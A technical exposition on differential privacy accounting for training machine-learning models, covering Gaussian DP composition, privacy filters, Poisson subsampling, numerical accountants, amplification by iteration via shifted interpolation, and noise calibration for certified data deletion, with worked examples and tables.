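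Their proof builds all the outputs from a single Gaussian draw. Let W₀ come from N(0,1) without the record and from N(μ₀,1) with it, and write m_k = μ_k/μ₀. A simulator that knows W₀, but not which distribution it came from, produces the first output as

W₁ = m₁W₀ + √(1 − m₁²) · V₁,

where V₁ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. W₁ has variance 1, and the record shifts its mean by m₁μ₀ = μ₁, just as in a real Gaussian step. The second output must be shifted by μ₂ and carry noise independent of the first. The simulator therefore starts from m₂W₀, adds a multiple of V₁ that cancels the correlation with W₁, and tops it up with new noise of variance

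(1 − m₁² − m₂²) / (1 − m₁²).

A variance cannot be negative, so this works exactly when m₁² + m₂² ≤ 1, which is the budget condition. For example, if m₁ = 0.6, m₂ can be at most 0.8. Simulating a step requires no information about later steps, so later steps can depend on earlier outputs. Everything the attacker sees is then post-processing of a single draw, W₀. The argument extends to non-Gaussian steps because any μ_k-GDP output can be simulated from a Gaussian one.

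Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, independently proved the same rule and used it to account for each record separately. Researchers had considered individual accounting in various forms for about a decade, and Feldman and Zrnic had built a similar filter using Rényi bounds instead of μ in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (2021). Every record has the same budget B and its own running total of squared μ values. Before each step, the algorithm computes each record's μ from the length of its gradient and leaves out any record whose total would exceed B². The models then satisfy B-GDP for the removal of any one record, but the guarantee doesn't cover the list of individual μ values, which depend on the records and can reveal something about them.

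Tracking privacy loss with μ instead of Rényi bounds allows longer training. In one of Feldman and Zrnic's settings, with σ = 100, Rényi accounting reaches ε = 0.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ after 420 steps. Using μ, Koskela and colleagues could run 495 steps for the same ε.

The benefit for accuracy was smaller. Koskela and colleagues trained a network on intensive-care records to predict which of 25 acute conditions a patient had, and compared groups such as patients with and without pneumonia. The model made its best predictions for the groups with the lowest average privacy cost. Once the filter began to drop records, the error kept falling for the best-predicted group but rose for the others. This makes sense because records with long gradients, which the model still fits badly, exhaust their budget first. With well-tuned settings, filtering hardly improved overall accuracy.

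A certificate should report the privacy budget, not the sum of the logged privacy losses. An operator who wants a smaller μ for an easy record must set a smaller budget for it before training, and the record may then be excluded before training ends.

### Filters that track whole trade-off functions

Many procedures are not Gaussian, and a single μ may describe them loosely. A "natural filter" instead combines the exact trade-off functions of all steps so far and stops before the result falls below a budget curve. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) independently showed that this filter can exceed its budget.

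The problem arises when the curves of two possible continuations cross, so that one reveals more at low false alarm rates and the other at high ones. Someone who has seen the first output can then pick the continuation that will reveal more given that output. Either continuation would stay within the budget if fixed in advance, but choosing between them after seeing the output exceeds it. Tran and colleagues constructed an example from ordinary private training steps that include each record with probability one half. One continuation consists of two steps that reveal equal amounts, and the other of a step that reveals almost nothing and a step that reveals a great deal.

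Gaussian curves never cross, because a smaller μ means more privacy at every false alarm rate. A combination of Gaussian steps is also Gaussian, so all such combinations can be ranked from most to least private. Regehr and colleagues proved that, apart from some degenerate procedures, the natural filter respects every budget if and only if all possible combinations of the permitted steps can be ranked this way. Even steps with a pure ε guarantee don't meet this condition.

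Regehr and colleagues showed that when the budget is an (ε, δ) pair, both numbers grow by at most a factor that is polylogarithmic in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. This limits the damage, but an operator can't put an unspecified factor on a certificate. Valid filters for (ε, δ) budgets exist, such as the one in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022), but Regehr and colleagues say these filters rely on conversions that make them looser than ordinary composition.

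An operator who adjusts the noise or the clipping ceiling during training can therefore still use the sum of squares to calculate the total privacy loss, as long as every step uses the full dataset. With random mini-batches, the sum of squares remains valid but leaves out the extra privacy protection that sampling provides.

### Random mini-batches

Computing the gradient on the full dataset at every step is slow, so most training code uses a small random batch. Under Poisson sampling, each record enters each batch independently with probability p. A record can affect a step only if it is in that step's batch, and the attacker doesn't know which batches contained it.

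Without the record, the rescaled output of a step comes from N(0,1). With it, the output comes from N(0,1) with probability 1 − p and from N(1/σ,1) with probability p. At a false alarm rate of α, the best test then detects the record with probability

(1 − p)·α + p·(1 − G_{1/σ}(α)).

With σ = 1 and a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate is 9.2% if every step uses the record and 1.08% if p = 0.01. This gain depends on keeping the batches secret, and it disappears if the operator publishes a log of which records were in each batch.

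But sampling does not lower μ. Regehr and colleagues point out that the smallest μ for which one sampled step is μ-GDP is exactly 1/σ, however small p is. This is because sampling multiplies the extra detections by the fixed factor p, while replacing N(1/σ,1) with any less shifted bell curve reduces detections by a factor that grows without limit as the threshold rises and false alarms become rarer. The sampled step is therefore easier to detect than any given Gaussian pair with μ below 1/σ once the threshold is high enough. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and T = 10,000 steps, the sum of squares gives μ = √T/σ = 100, which provides no meaningful protection.

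### The central limit approximation

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the record and its probability without it. The losses of successive steps add up, and a sum of many small, independent random terms is close to normal, so the total loss over many steps looks much more Gaussian than the loss of any single step. For a Gaussian pair with separation μ, the privacy loss is exactly normal with variance μ², so one can estimate μ by adding the variances of the steps and taking the square root.

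For a sampled step, let x be the rescaled output and r = exp(x/σ − 1/(2σ²)) the likelihood ratio that would apply if the record were certainly in the batch. With sampling the ratio is 1 + p(r − 1), and for small p its logarithm is close to p(r − 1). Without the record, r has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1, so the privacy loss of one step has a variance of about p²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). After T steps this gives

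μ ≈ p√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

In the example with 10,000 steps, μ is about 1.31 instead of 100.

Dong and colleagues proved a central limit theorem of this kind with an explicit error bound. The approximation can be very good in the middle of the curve. For 10 releases with ε ≈ 0.32 and δ = 0 each, the combined trade-off function is within 0.013 of G₁ everywhere. But a certificate with δ = 10⁻⁵ depends on events with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, and an error of 0.013 is over a thousand times larger. The general error bound shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so reducing it to 10⁻⁵ would take about 10 billion steps. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, also concludes that the standard error bound for the central limit theorem is too weak to prove a good composition rule.

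The approximation can also make training look more private than it is. Gopi and colleagues tested it with p = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷ and found that it can give an ε well below the true one, while Rényi accounting gives one well above it. With these settings, the exact formula for a single step already gives ε ≈ 0.13, but the approximation for 100 steps gives μ ≈ 0.019 and hence ε ≈ 0.08. Releasing 99 more models can't make the record harder to detect, so the approximate ε must be too low.

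The cause is the rare step in which the batch includes the record and the noise happens to expose it. The privacy loss from such a step is many times larger than usual. These rare losses add little to the variance, but they determine ε at δ = 10⁻⁷.

Tran and colleagues extended the central limit theorem to training in which the noise and clipping depend on earlier outputs, and tested the resulting approximation with 10 billion simulated runs per setting. The largest error in the trade-off function fell from 0.026 at p ≈ 0.2 to 0.0035 at p = 0.01. Even the smaller error is 350 times as large as a δ of 10⁻⁵, and at p = 0.1 the approximation clearly understated the privacy loss. The approximation is useful for planning a training run, but it is not reliable enough to be the basis for a certificate.

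### What numerical accountants do

A numerical accountant is a program that computes the distribution of the total privacy loss directly. It divides the range of possible losses into a fine grid and calculates the probability of each grid value for a single step. It then combines the steps by convolution, which computes the distribution of a sum of independent quantities from their individual distributions. The fast Fourier transform makes this quick even for thousands of steps. The program then calculates δ for any ε from the final distribution.

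The accountant must bound the error from rounding losses to the grid. If every step is off by one grid width h in the same direction, the total over k steps is off by kh. Gopi and colleagues shift the rounded distribution so that its mean matches the true one. The errors then tend to cancel, and the total error is at most h√(2k·ln(2/η)) except with probability η. For 10,000 steps, a grid width of 0.0001 and η = 10⁻¹⁰, the bound on the error in ε falls from 1 to about 0.07. A coarser grid is therefore enough, and for k identical steps the computing time grows only about as fast as √k.

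The accountant returns an upper and a lower bound on the true curve. When every step uses the full dataset, the exact answer is known to be μ = √k/σ, and Gopi and colleagues confirmed that it lies between their bounds. A certificate must use the upper bound on ε. Their program does not accept values of δ below 10⁻¹⁰, because rounding errors would make the results unreliable. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) lists several open-source accountants like this one. It also describes the saddle-point accountant, which reweights the distribution towards the rare large losses before applying the central limit theorem, to get precise bounds without a grid.

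An operator can summarize the accountant's curve with a single number, μ. Gomez and colleagues search for the smallest μ for which G_μ lies on or below the computed trade-off function. For the image classifier trained for 2,000 steps, with σ = 9.4 and p ≈ 0.33, they obtain μ = 1.57. The central limit formula gives 1.56, so it is accurate here. As a rule of thumb, they find that μ describes the whole curve well when σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. Gopi and colleagues' test case, with σ = 0.8, is outside this range.

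Strictly speaking, the classifier is not 1.57-GDP. The record has a chance of about 10⁻⁹⁶⁹ of being in all 2,000 batches, so the argument for a single step also applies to the whole run. No μ below √T/σ ≈ 4.8 is valid at sufficiently small false alarm rates. The numerical curve can give 1.57 only if it leaves out these rates. No real attacker operates at such rates, but the definition of μ-GDP includes them. A certificate that reports 1.57 should therefore state the lowest false alarm rate that the accountant covered, or give the accountant's upper bound as an (ε, δ) pair instead.

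### When the code does not sample as the analysis assumes

These calculations assume Poisson sampling, in which batch sizes vary and a record may appear twice in one pass over the data or not at all. Much training code instead shuffles the dataset and splits it into equal batches, so each record appears exactly once per pass. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, say this mismatch is well documented and known to cause privacy violations. Shuffling can give substantially weaker protection than the Poisson analysis suggests.

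An operator who shuffled the data can use a bound that ignores the randomness of the shuffle. Each record enters one batch per pass, so μ is at most √E/σ after E passes, provided that the reference run leaves the deleted record's place in its batch empty. In the example with σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, training makes 100 passes over the data, and the bound gives μ = 10, compared with about 1.31 under Poisson sampling. The true value for shuffling may be well below 10, but entering p = 0.01 into a Poisson accountant does not establish that.

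Limiting the batch size causes a different problem. Poisson sampling sometimes selects more records than fit in memory, and the code then discards the excess at random. If the deleted record was in a full batch, its removal makes room for another record, so the sum changes by two gradients instead of one. Assuming this doubled sensitivity at every step would be equivalent to halving σ. At σ = 1, this raises the central limit estimate of μ by a factor of 5.6. A 2025 analysis by Ganesh applies the doubled sensitivity only when a batch can overflow, which helps only if the operator keeps the average batch well below the maximum size.

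The Poisson analysis also assumes that nobody sees the size of each batch. This assumption is usually harmless when one trusted operator trains the model. But when many phones or hospitals send their own updates, the server can count the messages, which reveals some information about who took part.

Feldman and colleagues solve both problems by adding a random number of empty dummy records to each batch. The dummies obscure the count, and a removed record is in effect replaced by a dummy instead of another person's data, so the sensitivity no longer doubles. With a well-chosen distribution, the extra privacy loss was below 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For a million records and p = 0.001, this is about 32 dummies in a batch of 1,000.

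## Lowering the cost when only the final model is released

Most operators release only the last model of a training run. The sum of squares then often overstates the privacy loss, because noise from later steps also helps hide the record. Researchers call this effect amplification by iteration.

The effect is easiest to see when the gradient steps do nothing and only the noise moves the parameters. Suppose a run has 100 steps and uses the record only in the first, where it shifts the parameters by s = ν. For an attacker who sees the first model, μ is 1, and composition gives the same value for the whole run. In the last model the shift is still s, but the noise is now the sum of 100 independent draws, with standard deviation 10ν, so μ is 0.1.

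Gradient steps can help further by pulling parameter vectors together. A step has contraction factor c if the distance between any two vectors after the step is at most c times the distance before it. If the training error is convex and its curvature never exceeds M, a step size η of up to 2/M gives c ≤ 1. If the curvature is also at least m > 0 in every direction, which makes the error strongly convex, then c = max(|1 − ηm|, |1 − ηM|), which is below 1 for any step size under 2/M. At η = 1/M, c is 1 − m/M.

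In practice m usually comes from a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which makes m at least λ. The penalty's gradient is unbounded, but it is the same with and without the record, so it does not add to the step sensitivity. An operator who clips gradients should therefore clip each example's gradient before adding the penalty's. For ridge and logistic regression, clipping keeps the loss convex, which preserves the contraction. Neural networks have no such guarantee and need other methods.

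### From Rényi bounds to trade-off functions

*Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea that the privacy loss can be smaller when only the final model is released. One of its theorems covers a single pass over the data in which each step uses one record. If two datasets differ only in the record used at step t of n, the Rényi divergence between their final models is at most that between N(0,1) and N(μ,1) with μ = (s/ν)/√(n + 1 − t). In a run over 10,000 records, this μ is a hundred times smaller for the first record than for the last. The order of the records can be public, unlike the batches in Poisson sampling. The last record gains no extra privacy because no noise is added after its step, so Feldman and colleagues suggest finishing the run on public data, which adds noise after every private record has been used.

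Their proof tracks the shifted divergence, which is the smallest Rényi divergence achievable by moving every point of the first distribution by at most an allowance z. When the record moves a gradient step by s, the proof raises the allowance by s. At each noise draw, it can lower the allowance by any amount a, which adds a term proportional to a²/ν² to the bound. If the allowance is back at zero after the last step, the sum of these terms bounds the ordinary divergence.

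This argument did not carry over to trade-off functions. A Rényi bound needs a moved distribution that works well at only one order, while a trade-off function needs one that works well at every false alarm rate at once. It was not clear that such a distribution exists until Bok and colleagues explicitly constructed one in 2024, using a technique they call shifted interpolation. Later papers have used the result, including *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025), which deals with many devices that train a model together.

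Privacy-loss dynamics is another way to bound the privacy loss from releasing only the final model. Its bound approaches a plateau exponentially fast, according to *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026). However, it relies on strong convexity, whereas amplification by iteration only requires that steps not move parameter vectors farther apart.

### The auxiliary path

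Let θ(k) be the parameters after k steps when training uses the record, and θ′(k) the parameters when it does not. Both runs start at the same point and take n steps, numbered k = 0 to n − 1. At step k, the first run applies the gradient step φ_k and the second applies φ′_k, and both add noise of standard deviation ν_k. All the gradient steps have contraction factor c. The record can change the result of gradient step k by at most s_k, which is zero when the step does not use the record. We want to know how well an attacker can tell θ(n) from θ′(n).

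Bok and colleagues add a third path θ̃(k), which exists only in the proof. It starts where θ′ starts and ends exactly at θ(n):

θ̃(k+1) = λ(k+1) · φ_k(θ(k)) + (1 − λ(k+1)) · φ′_k(θ̃(k)) + ν_k ξ_k.

The weight λ(k+1) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the third path moves towards the first in that step. The last weight is 1, so θ̃(n) equals θ(n). θ̃(k+1) and θ(k+1) share the same noise draw ξ_k, while θ′ has independent noise.

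Because θ and θ̃ share their noise, it cancels when we subtract one from the other. What remains is 1 − λ(k+1) times the distance between φ_k(θ(k)) and φ′_k(θ̃(k)). If the two paths were at most z(k) apart before the step, contraction has reduced this to c·z(k), and the record can add up to s_k. The weight then splits the total into a part a(k+1) that the step closes and a part z(k+1) that stays open:

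z(k+1) + a(k+1) = c·z(k) + s_k, with z(0) = z(n) = 0.

The other half of the argument compares θ̃ with θ′. The point θ̃(k+1) equals φ′_k(θ̃(k)) plus a fresh noise draw displaced by at most a(k+1), while θ′(k+1) equals φ′_k(θ′(k)) plus a fresh noise draw with no displacement. An attacker given the earlier point and the noise separately could apply φ′_k to the point and add the noise, so they would know at least as much as someone who sees only the sum. The earlier point reveals the same information as before, and the noise is a single Gaussian release with μ = a(k+1)/ν_k. The displacement may be random, since it depends on θ(k), but a random displacement is no easier to detect than a fixed one of the maximum length.

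We can apply this argument to the last step, then to the one before it, and so on back to the start, where θ̃ and θ′ are the same point and reveal nothing. The final model therefore satisfies

μ² = Σ (a(k+1)/ν_k)².

Composition is the special case in which every step closes its whole gap, so a(k+1) = s_k. Leaving part of the gap open usually gives a smaller μ, because contraction shrinks that part without adding to μ. Take two steps with c = 0.5 and both sensitivities and noise levels equal to 1. Composition gives μ = √2 ≈ 1.41. If the first step closes only 0.6 of the gap, the remaining 0.4 shrinks to 0.2, and the second step closes 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. The total is then μ = √(0.36 + 1.44) ≈ 1.34.

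### Choosing the shifts

The amounts a(k+1) can vary, but they have to satisfy one equation. Multiply the gap recursion for step k by c^(n−1−k) and add up all the steps. The z terms cancel in pairs, which leaves

Σ c^(n−1−k) a(k+1) = Σ c^(n−1−k) s_k = N.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the two sums of squares, then gives

N² ≤ V · Σ (a(k+1)/ν_k)², where V = Σ c^(2(n−1−k)) ν_k².

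So no choice of shifts can bring μ below N/√V. The choice that reaches this value is a(k+1) = (N/V)·ν_k²·c^(n−1−k), which closes more of the gap in steps that are late or have a lot of noise. In the two-step example, N = 1.5 and V = 1.25, and the formula gives the shifts 0.6 and 1.2 used above. The bound is

μ = N/√V.

This is again a shift divided by a standard deviation. N is the furthest the record can move the final parameters, given that every later step shrinks earlier movements by c. V is the variance the noise would have at the end if every step shrank distances by exactly c.

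Bok and colleagues work out the shifts for several standard training schemes. Benarroch and colleagues derive this version, in which sensitivity and noise can differ from step to step, and relax one of the assumptions. The original theorem requires s_k to bound the record's effect at every possible parameter vector, but the proof uses the bound only at the points that θ(k) visits, so a bound that holds along every path the run could take is enough. The bound must still be a fixed number, so the gradient lengths logged during a single noisy run do not qualify.

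### When the formula gives too small a value

N/√V is valid only if the run can actually carry out the best choice of shifts. A step cannot close a gap that has not opened yet, so z(k) must never be negative. Write N_j and V_j for the parts of the two sums that come from the first j steps. Benarroch and colleagues show that the formula holds exactly when

V_j/V ≤ N_j/N for every j.

At every point in the run, the share of the total noise added so far must not exceed the share of the total sensitivity accumulated so far. This condition always holds when sensitivity and noise are constant, but it fails when much of the noise is added before the record has had its effect.

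Noise added before the record is used may not count. Suppose only the second step in the two-step example uses the record. Then N = 1, V = 1.25 and the formula gives μ ≈ 0.89. But the contraction factor of 0.5 is only an upper limit, so the second gradient step might send every starting point to the same place. That would erase the noise from the first step and leave μ = 1. If the record's effect came first, such a step would not weaken privacy, because it would erase that effect along with the noise.

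If the condition fails, the operator has to find the best shifts numerically. The task is to minimise Σ (a(k+1)/ν_k)² subject to

z(k+1) = c·z(k) + s_k − a(k+1), 0 ≤ a(k+1) ≤ c·z(k) + s_k, z(0) = z(n) = 0.

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably because every local minimum is also a global one. The answer is always larger than N/√V, so an operator who uses that formula without checking the condition certifies more privacy than they have proved.

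The optimum is never worse than composition, because setting a(k+1) = s_k and z(k) = 0 throughout meets all the constraints and reproduces the sum of squares from composition. Any other shifts that meet the constraints also give a valid μ, though it may not be the smallest. The recipient of a certificate can therefore check it without a solver, by substituting the listed shifts into the constraints and adding up their squares.

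### Constant sensitivity and noise

If every step has the same sensitivity s and noise ν, both sums are geometric series:

N = s(1 − cⁿ)/(1 − c) and V = ν²(1 − c²ⁿ)/(1 − c²).

Dividing N by √V gives

μ = (s/ν) · √( (1 + c)/(1 − c) · (1 − cⁿ)/(1 + cⁿ) ),

which is the formula that Bok and colleagues proved for strongly convex losses. As c approaches 1, it becomes (s/ν)√n, the result of composition. When c is below 1, μ never exceeds (s/ν)√((1 + c)/(1 − c)), however long training continues.

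The table applies the formula to a step cost of s/ν = 0.05.

| Contraction factor c | μ after 100 steps | μ after 1,000 steps | Limit for endless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as composition) | 0.50 | 1.58 | none |
| 0.995 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

At c = 0.99, hiding the intermediate models makes almost no difference after 100 steps, but after 1,000 steps it more than halves μ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this reduces ε from about 7.5 to about 2.9.

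The privacy loss levels off because the influence of earlier steps fades. With c = 0.99, a sensitivity from 90 steps before the last has 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40 of the last step's weight in N. Over a long run, N approaches the equivalent of 100 full sensitivities. Earlier noise also fades, so V approaches the equivalent of about 50 full noise variances. The ratio N/√V therefore approaches 100 × 0.05/√50 ≈ 0.71.

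The privacy bound improves much more for a record that the run used only once. Suppose that use came 90 steps before the last, again with a μ of 0.05 for the step. By the final model, the record's shift has shrunk to 0.40 of its original size and is masked by the noise from 91 steps, so μ is about 0.003, a sixteenth of the 0.05 that composition gives.

For strongly convex losses, the constant-sensitivity formula is exact when the step size is at most 2/(M + m), meaning that no smaller μ holds for all losses with the same constants, although a particular loss may leak less. Bok and colleagues show this with a pair of quadratic losses for which the gradient step maps θ to cθ without the record and to cθ plus a fixed shift of length s with it. Both final models are then Gaussian with the same standard deviation, and the distance between their means divided by that standard deviation equals μ.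 The formula also agrees with an earlier result for the limit of very small steps and endless training. In that limit, noisy gradient descent with ν = √(2η) draws θ from a distribution whose density is proportional to e^(−f(θ)). If the record's gradient has length at most L, the formula gives μ = L/√m, which other researchers had already proved by a different method.

The privacy savings depend on keeping intermediate models secret. Feldman and colleagues point out that the usual form of federated learning does not meet this requirement, because participants receive each new version of the model. Releasing a few checkpoints gives a bound between those for releasing only the final model and releasing every model. Each checkpoint gives the attacker a new known starting point, so the operator can bound the stretch of training before each release separately, then take the square root of the sum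 of the squared bounds. With c = 0.99, publishing every hundredth model of the 1,000-step run gives 0.48 × √10 ≈ 1.52, almost as much as the 1.58 for publishing all of them.

### How much contraction saves in practice

With constant sensitivity and noise, the percentage reduction in μ depends almost entirely on n(1 − c), where n is the number of steps. An n(1 − c) of 0.8 reduces μ by about 2.5%, and a value of about 8 halves it. An operator can calculate n(1 − c) from the step size and the penalty before training starts.

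Two cases from Benarroch and colleagues show how wide the range is. The first is a ridge regression with 38,400 records and 1,537 parameters, in which every input vector has length at most 1. The contraction factor is about 0.91, so over 800 steps n(1 − c) is about 73. The bound for the final model is μ ≈ 0.42, compared with 2.6 by composition. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these correspond to ε = 1.64 and ε ≈ 14. The gradients of squared error are unbounded, so the calculation first derives a limit that holds throughout the run except with probability 10⁻⁸, and adds that probability to δ.

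The second case is their regression for depth in photographs, with the same number of records, parameters and steps and the same penalty. The bound for the final model was only about 2.4% below the composition bound because the image features have much larger norms. The largest curvature of the training error is about 3.9 million, compared with about 42,000 in the calculation. The step size has to be smaller in the same proportion, so the penalty pulls the parameters together by only 0.1% per step, and n(1 − c) is about 0.8.

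A larger penalty would increase the contraction, but it also changes the model. In the depth regression, raising the penalty tenfold from its best value increased the error on validation images from 0.71 to 1.46 metres. Benarroch and colleagues chose the penalty by validation error alone, which seems right to me as a general rule, and privacy accounting should use whatever value of c results.

### Convex losses on a bounded set

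Without strong convexity, c is 1 and the formula for constant sensitivity gives no improvement over composition. A different limit applies if the operator keeps the parameters in a bounded convex set by moving them to the nearest point of the set whenever a step takes them outside. This projection never increases the distance between two points and uses no information about the record, so the proof still works.

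Let D be the diameter of the set, the largest distance between any two of its points. The paths θ and θ′ can then never be more than D apart. Bok and colleagues therefore start the auxiliary path late, at a point w steps before the end, with an open gap of D. The last w steps have to close D plus w new sensitivities of size s, and the cheapest way is to close the same amount in each step. This gives

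μ = (1/ν) · (s√w + D/√w).

Increasing w adds more sensitivities but leaves more steps to close the initial gap. The best choice is w = D/s, which gives μ = 2√(sD)/ν when D/s is a whole number and slightly more otherwise. This bound does not depend on the total number of steps, and it is lower than the composition bound once the run is longer than 4D/s steps. Bok and colleagues show that, when the noise is small enough, no valid bound can be lower by more than a constant factor.

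With s/ν = 0.05 and a set of diameter D = 100s, the limit is μ = 1, which composition reaches after 400 steps. But if s = 0.001, that diameter is only 0.1. With the same s and ν, a set of diameter 10 has a limit of μ = 10, which composition reaches only after 40,000 steps. Training can therefore continue indefinitely with finite privacy loss, but for sets of a practical size that loss may be too high to certify.

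### Batches in a fixed order

Many training programs split the data into l batches and go through them in the same order on every pass. A record then has nonzero sensitivity in only one step per pass. As with shuffled batches, composition gives μ = (s/ν)√E after E passes, but this ignores the noise in all the other steps. The gap recursion includes those steps, which can close part of the gap created by the record.

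The record's place in the order matters. Noise from before its first use does not count, for the reason given above, and Benarroch and colleagues start both sums at that first use. A record in the first batch benefits from all the noise in the run. For a record in the last batch, the final step of training uses it again, and no later noise covers that use. The condition for N/√V then fails if there is more than one pass and more than one batch. Bok and colleagues give shifts for this worst case that lead to

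μ = (s/ν) · √( 1 + c^(2l−2) · (1 − c²)/(1 − c^l)² · (1 − c^(l(E−1)))/(1 + c^(l(E−1))) ).

The 1 under the root accounts for the last use in full, and the rest accounts for all earlier uses. When c is close to 1, the expression is roughly (s/ν)√(1 + (E − 1)/l), so the earlier uses add about 1/l as much to the squared privacy parameter as they would under composition.

Bok and colleagues tested the bound on logistic regression for MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, split into 40 batches of 1,500. The table gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ for the same training runs under three accounting methods, and for similar runs with randomly drawn batches.

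| Passes over the data | Composition, fixed order | Rényi bound, fixed order | Shifted interpolation, fixed order | Composition, random batches | Test accuracy, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 90.1% |
| 100 | 49.9 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 83.8 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 10.1 | 91.4% |

The drop from 83.8 to 7.6 overstates the practical gain, because an operator limited to composition would choose random batches, which give the same accuracy. Compared with that, the new bound barely reduces ε at 50 passes and reduces it by about a quarter at 200.

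Contraction contributes very little to these results. The penalty gives c = 0.9999, and the bound after 200 passes is μ = 1.59. It would be 1.63 with c = 1, while composition gives 9.43. Nearly all of the saving comes from the noise in the 39 steps of each pass that do not use the record. The bound cannot be improved much, because a lower bound by Bok and colleagues implies that no guarantee for all losses with these constants can go below about 1.46. These values of μ apply when a record's contents change. They are half as large when the record is removed, about 0.80 after 200 passes, provided that its place in the batch stays empty.

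The fixed-order formula does not apply to code that reshuffles the data before every pass, because a record can come last in one pass and first in the next. The recursion works for any schedule that does not depend on the data or the noise, so an operator can save the batch order, enter s_k at the steps that used the record and zero elsewhere, and solve the quadratic program. The resulting μ holds even if the attacker knows the order.

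For batches drawn at random, Bok and colleagues let the auxiliary path share both the noise and the draws that decide whether the record is in a batch. The resulting privacy bounds stop growing with the length of training, for strongly convex losses and for convex losses on a bounded set. However, the proof at least doubles the sensitivity in the sampled steps it counts, so for short runs a numerical accountant that composes the steps in the ordinary way gives a tighter privacy bound.

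## Setting the deletion noise after training without noise

With the pipeline comparison, an operator can train without noise and add it only when someone requests a deletion. Benarroch and colleagues point out that the model loses no accuracy if no one makes a request. Their theorem for this case covers any smooth convex loss, provided the contraction factor c is at most 1.

During training, the operator keeps one number g for each record, starting at zero. At every step the code measures the length of the record's gradient, multiplies it by the step size to get s_k, and updates

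g ← c·g + s_k.

When a request arrives, the operator picks a target μ and a number of steps K, then runs K noisy steps on the retained set with step noise

ν = c^K·g / (μ·√(Σ c^(2k))),

where k runs from 0 to K − 1. The result meets the target μ for that request. The formula is the earlier bound μ = N/√V solved for the noise, with N = c^K·g.

When training adds no noise, the operator can base a certificate on the logged gradient lengths, which is not possible for a noisy run. Training is deterministic and starts from fixed parameters chosen independently of the data, so the same dataset always gives the same lengths. The operator therefore needs neither clipping nor a Lipschitz bound, and the method works for squared error.

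### Why noiseless steps do not make μ infinite

Composition adds (s_k/ν_k)² for every step, so the sum is infinite if ν_k = 0. This is correct for an attacker who sees the models produced during training, because no noise hides the record in them. It is easier to bound what an attacker can learn from the final model alone.

The certificate compares two runs, one with the record and one without it, that start at the same point. After k steps, the next step shrinks the distance between them to at most c times its size, and the record adds at most s_k. g is updated by the same rule, so at the end of training it is an upper bound on the distance between the two trained models. In the deletion phase, both runs apply the same gradient steps to the same retained data, with the same amount of noise. The noise therefore only has to hide a gap of at most g, which keeps shrinking as the noise accumulates.

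In the proof with the auxiliary path, the K deletion steps close the whole gap, so the training steps add nothing to the privacy loss. The condition for using N/√V always holds, because all the noise comes after the record has had its full effect.

### A worked example

If c = 0.99 and a record has s_k = 0.001 at each of T = 100 training steps, g is 0.001 after the first step, 0.00199 after the second and 0.0634 after the last. Without contraction, g would be 0.1 after the last step.

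The target is ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which means μ = 0.268. With K = 10 deletion steps, c^K is 0.904 and the gap shrinks to 0.0573. The sum of the ten powers of c² is 9.15, and its square root is 3.02. The step noise is then

ν = 0.0573 / (0.268 × 3.02) ≈ 0.071.

An operator who skipped the deletion steps and added noise once to the trained model would need 0.0634/0.268 ≈ 0.237.

The operator adds the smaller noise ten times, so its per-step standard deviation understates the total. If every step shrinks distances by a factor of exactly 0.99, the ten draws build up to a standard deviation of 0.071 × 3.02 ≈ 0.214. That is 0.904 times the standard deviation of the single draw, so in this worst case the ten steps reduce the total noise only by the factor c^K.

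| Deletion steps K | Cost relative to retraining | Step noise ν | Accumulated noise if every step shrinks distances by exactly c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one draw on the trained model) | 0% | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.071 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.013 | 0.087 |

The last row is there for comparison only. An operator willing to run 100 steps could retrain and add no noise at all.

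Real models usually do better than the last column, because c describes only the direction in which the training error curves least. In a direction with curvature h, a gradient step multiplies distances by 1 − ηh (exactly, if the error is quadratic). With η = 1/M, this factor is zero in the direction of greatest curvature, so each step there removes the noise from the previous step and only the final draw of 0.071 remains. In a direction where the factor is 0.9, the ten draws combine to 0.152.

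This helps accuracy because noise raises the training error most in directions where the error curves most sharply. The expected rise from noise along one direction is half the curvature times the noise variance. In the direction of highest curvature, ten noisy steps therefore raise the error about one-eleventh as much as the single draw of 0.237. This advantage disappears if the error curves equally in all directions.

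The operator must keep both the original model and the intermediate deletion models secret. After the first of the ten deletion steps, the gap can still be as large as 0.0628 and only one draw of noise has been added, so releasing that intermediate model would give μ ≈ 0.89.

### Storage, computation and groups

The method stores one number per record, about 8 megabytes for a million records in double precision. Updating these numbers takes one multiplication and one addition per record at each step. The method also needs the length of every record's gradient. For linear models, this takes little compute because it is the length of the input vector times the length of the prediction error. Benarroch and colleagues trained a classifier on 20,000 images for 1,000 steps in 5.2 seconds on a laptop, including the updates to all 20,000 running totals. A deletion takes K/T as much compute as a full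 retraining.

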